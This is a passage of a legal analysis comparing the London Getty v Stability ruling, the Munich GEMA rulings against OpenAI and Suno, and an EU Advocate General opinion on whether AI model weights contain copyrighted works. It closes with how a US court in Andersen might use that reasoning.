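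Getty argued that the weights fit this definition because Stability had made them by copying photographs abroad, which would have been infringement if done in Britain. It said that anyone who brought the weights into the country was therefore importing an infringing copy.

The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a downloaded model can be one. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, which excludes a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" and never has (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright*).

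Her reading is sensible. If a historian illegally photocopies fifty books and then writes her own, we would not call her book an infringing copy of the fifty. Getty can reply that the test under section 27 is whether making the article would have infringed, and that making these weights required an enormous amount of copying. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues on appeal that an infringing copy does not have to involve an actual copy. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally.

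The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, but no decision appears to have been published by early December. If Getty wins, a developer that trained a model abroad without permission could infringe by bringing it into Britain even if the model had memorised nothing, so extraction tests would hardly matter to such a claim.

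### The EU court may leave the question open

The Munich court applied a right defined by EU law, so the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on what that right covers. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian publisher sued over Gemini chatbot answers that drew on the publisher's news articles, and the Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training.

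The court may not answer those two questions. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November, advises the judges to reject both as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles. Maciej Szpunar is one of the court's advisers, and his opinions do not bind it. He still discusses training, stating in a heading that using works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction. Under that heading, he treats "the trained model in itself" separately from the training. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

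His main advice, covered in Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026), concerns answers based on retrieved web pages. Those answers reveal little about what a model's weights contain, because Gemini consults the article when the user asks the question. If the judges follow him, the Munich appeal court will have to interpret Article 2 without their guidance on models, unless it refers a question of its own. The lower court saw no need to refer one in *Suno*.

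### Why London and Munich disagreed

The statutes explain less of the difference between the rulings than one might expect. The English Act defines copying to include storing a work electronically in any medium, so an English judge who found a song in a model's weights could call the model a copy under that definition. A German judge who found no song in the weights would have had no reproduction to prohibit.

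The statutes affected which claims Getty and GEMA could bring. With no evidence of training in Britain, Getty had to rely on rules written for importers. GEMA could claim ordinary reproduction based on models stored on servers in Germany, wherever the training had taken place. In *Suno* it could even sue over the American training, because a German rule lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer in the same court. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that other copyright owners cannot use that rule.

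The two courts reached different results mainly because they had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA chose nine songs, obtained text resembling each one from the model, and ruled out the web as the source. In London, Getty's theory didn't require the model to store any photograph, so the trial didn't depend on whether a particular picture could be recovered. The London judge's description of Stable Diffusion is broader than the Carlini study supports, but she was deciding Getty's case, and the study recovered none of Getty's pictures.

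The type of model probably explains part of the result, since a match is easier to find and check in text than in pictures. But the Munich court found that Suno, which generates sound, had retained melodies, so courts can apply this reasoning beyond text. How often a work appears in the training data is likely to matter more, which favours the owners of hit songs over the owners of most stock photographs.

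### What an American court could use

None of these judgments binds a US court, though a judge may find the reasoning persuasive. The Munich court's treatment of fixation is the most useful part. It held that a work can be in the weights even if nobody can say which numbers contain it. That is compatible with Section 101, and Orrick had already accepted in *Andersen* that mathematical form is no obstacle at the pleading stage. The Munich court decided the question after evidence, and its ruling offers a simple way to prove that a model contains a work. The plaintiff names the work, asks the model for it in plain words, rules out other sources and compares the output with the original.

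An American court would probably want more evidence than GEMA offered. US parties normally present their own experts, and a jury may decide disputed facts. A judge would probably allow some expert evidence on whether one match in 176 attempts shows memorisation. The German ruling on text and data mining would not guide a US court, because US law has no equivalent exception. A judge who found a song in the weights would still have to consider fair use, which could excuse the copy.

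The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. It held that Suno's downloads were reproductions and rejected fair use on all four factors. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the works in those cases had not resurfaced in the outputs. But it left open whether the weights are also copies under US law (according to Conventus Law), which is the issue in the judgment most relevant to the *Andersen* parties.

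Its fair use analysis also departs from American practice in places. The judges counted Suno's evasion of the YouTube restriction as bad faith, but in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use.

In *Andersen*, Stability can cite the London judgment for the distinction between learning from a picture and containing it. The artists can reply that they allege Stable Diffusion holds their works, whereas Getty did not need to prove storage and did not try to. Neither side can use the English concept of an "infringing copy" directly. Section 602 of the US Copyright Act also restricts imports of copies whose making would have infringed, but the imported object must itself be a copy, meaning the work is fixed in it. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument that no actual copy is needed, an American judge could not easily follow that ruling.

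The results in Munich and London may be consistent with a single American rule. Lemley and Cooper (*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, 2026) find the US statute and case law largely unhelpful on whether a model's weights are a copy. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but he and Cooper call the predicted result unsatisfying as policy.

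Under that rule OpenAI would probably still lose, because a song's title was enough to make the model output its lyrics. Getty would also lose, unless it could show that a simple prompt recovers one of its photographs. The outcome for Suno would vary by song, since a tune that appears within four attempts is much easier to extract than one that takes 176.
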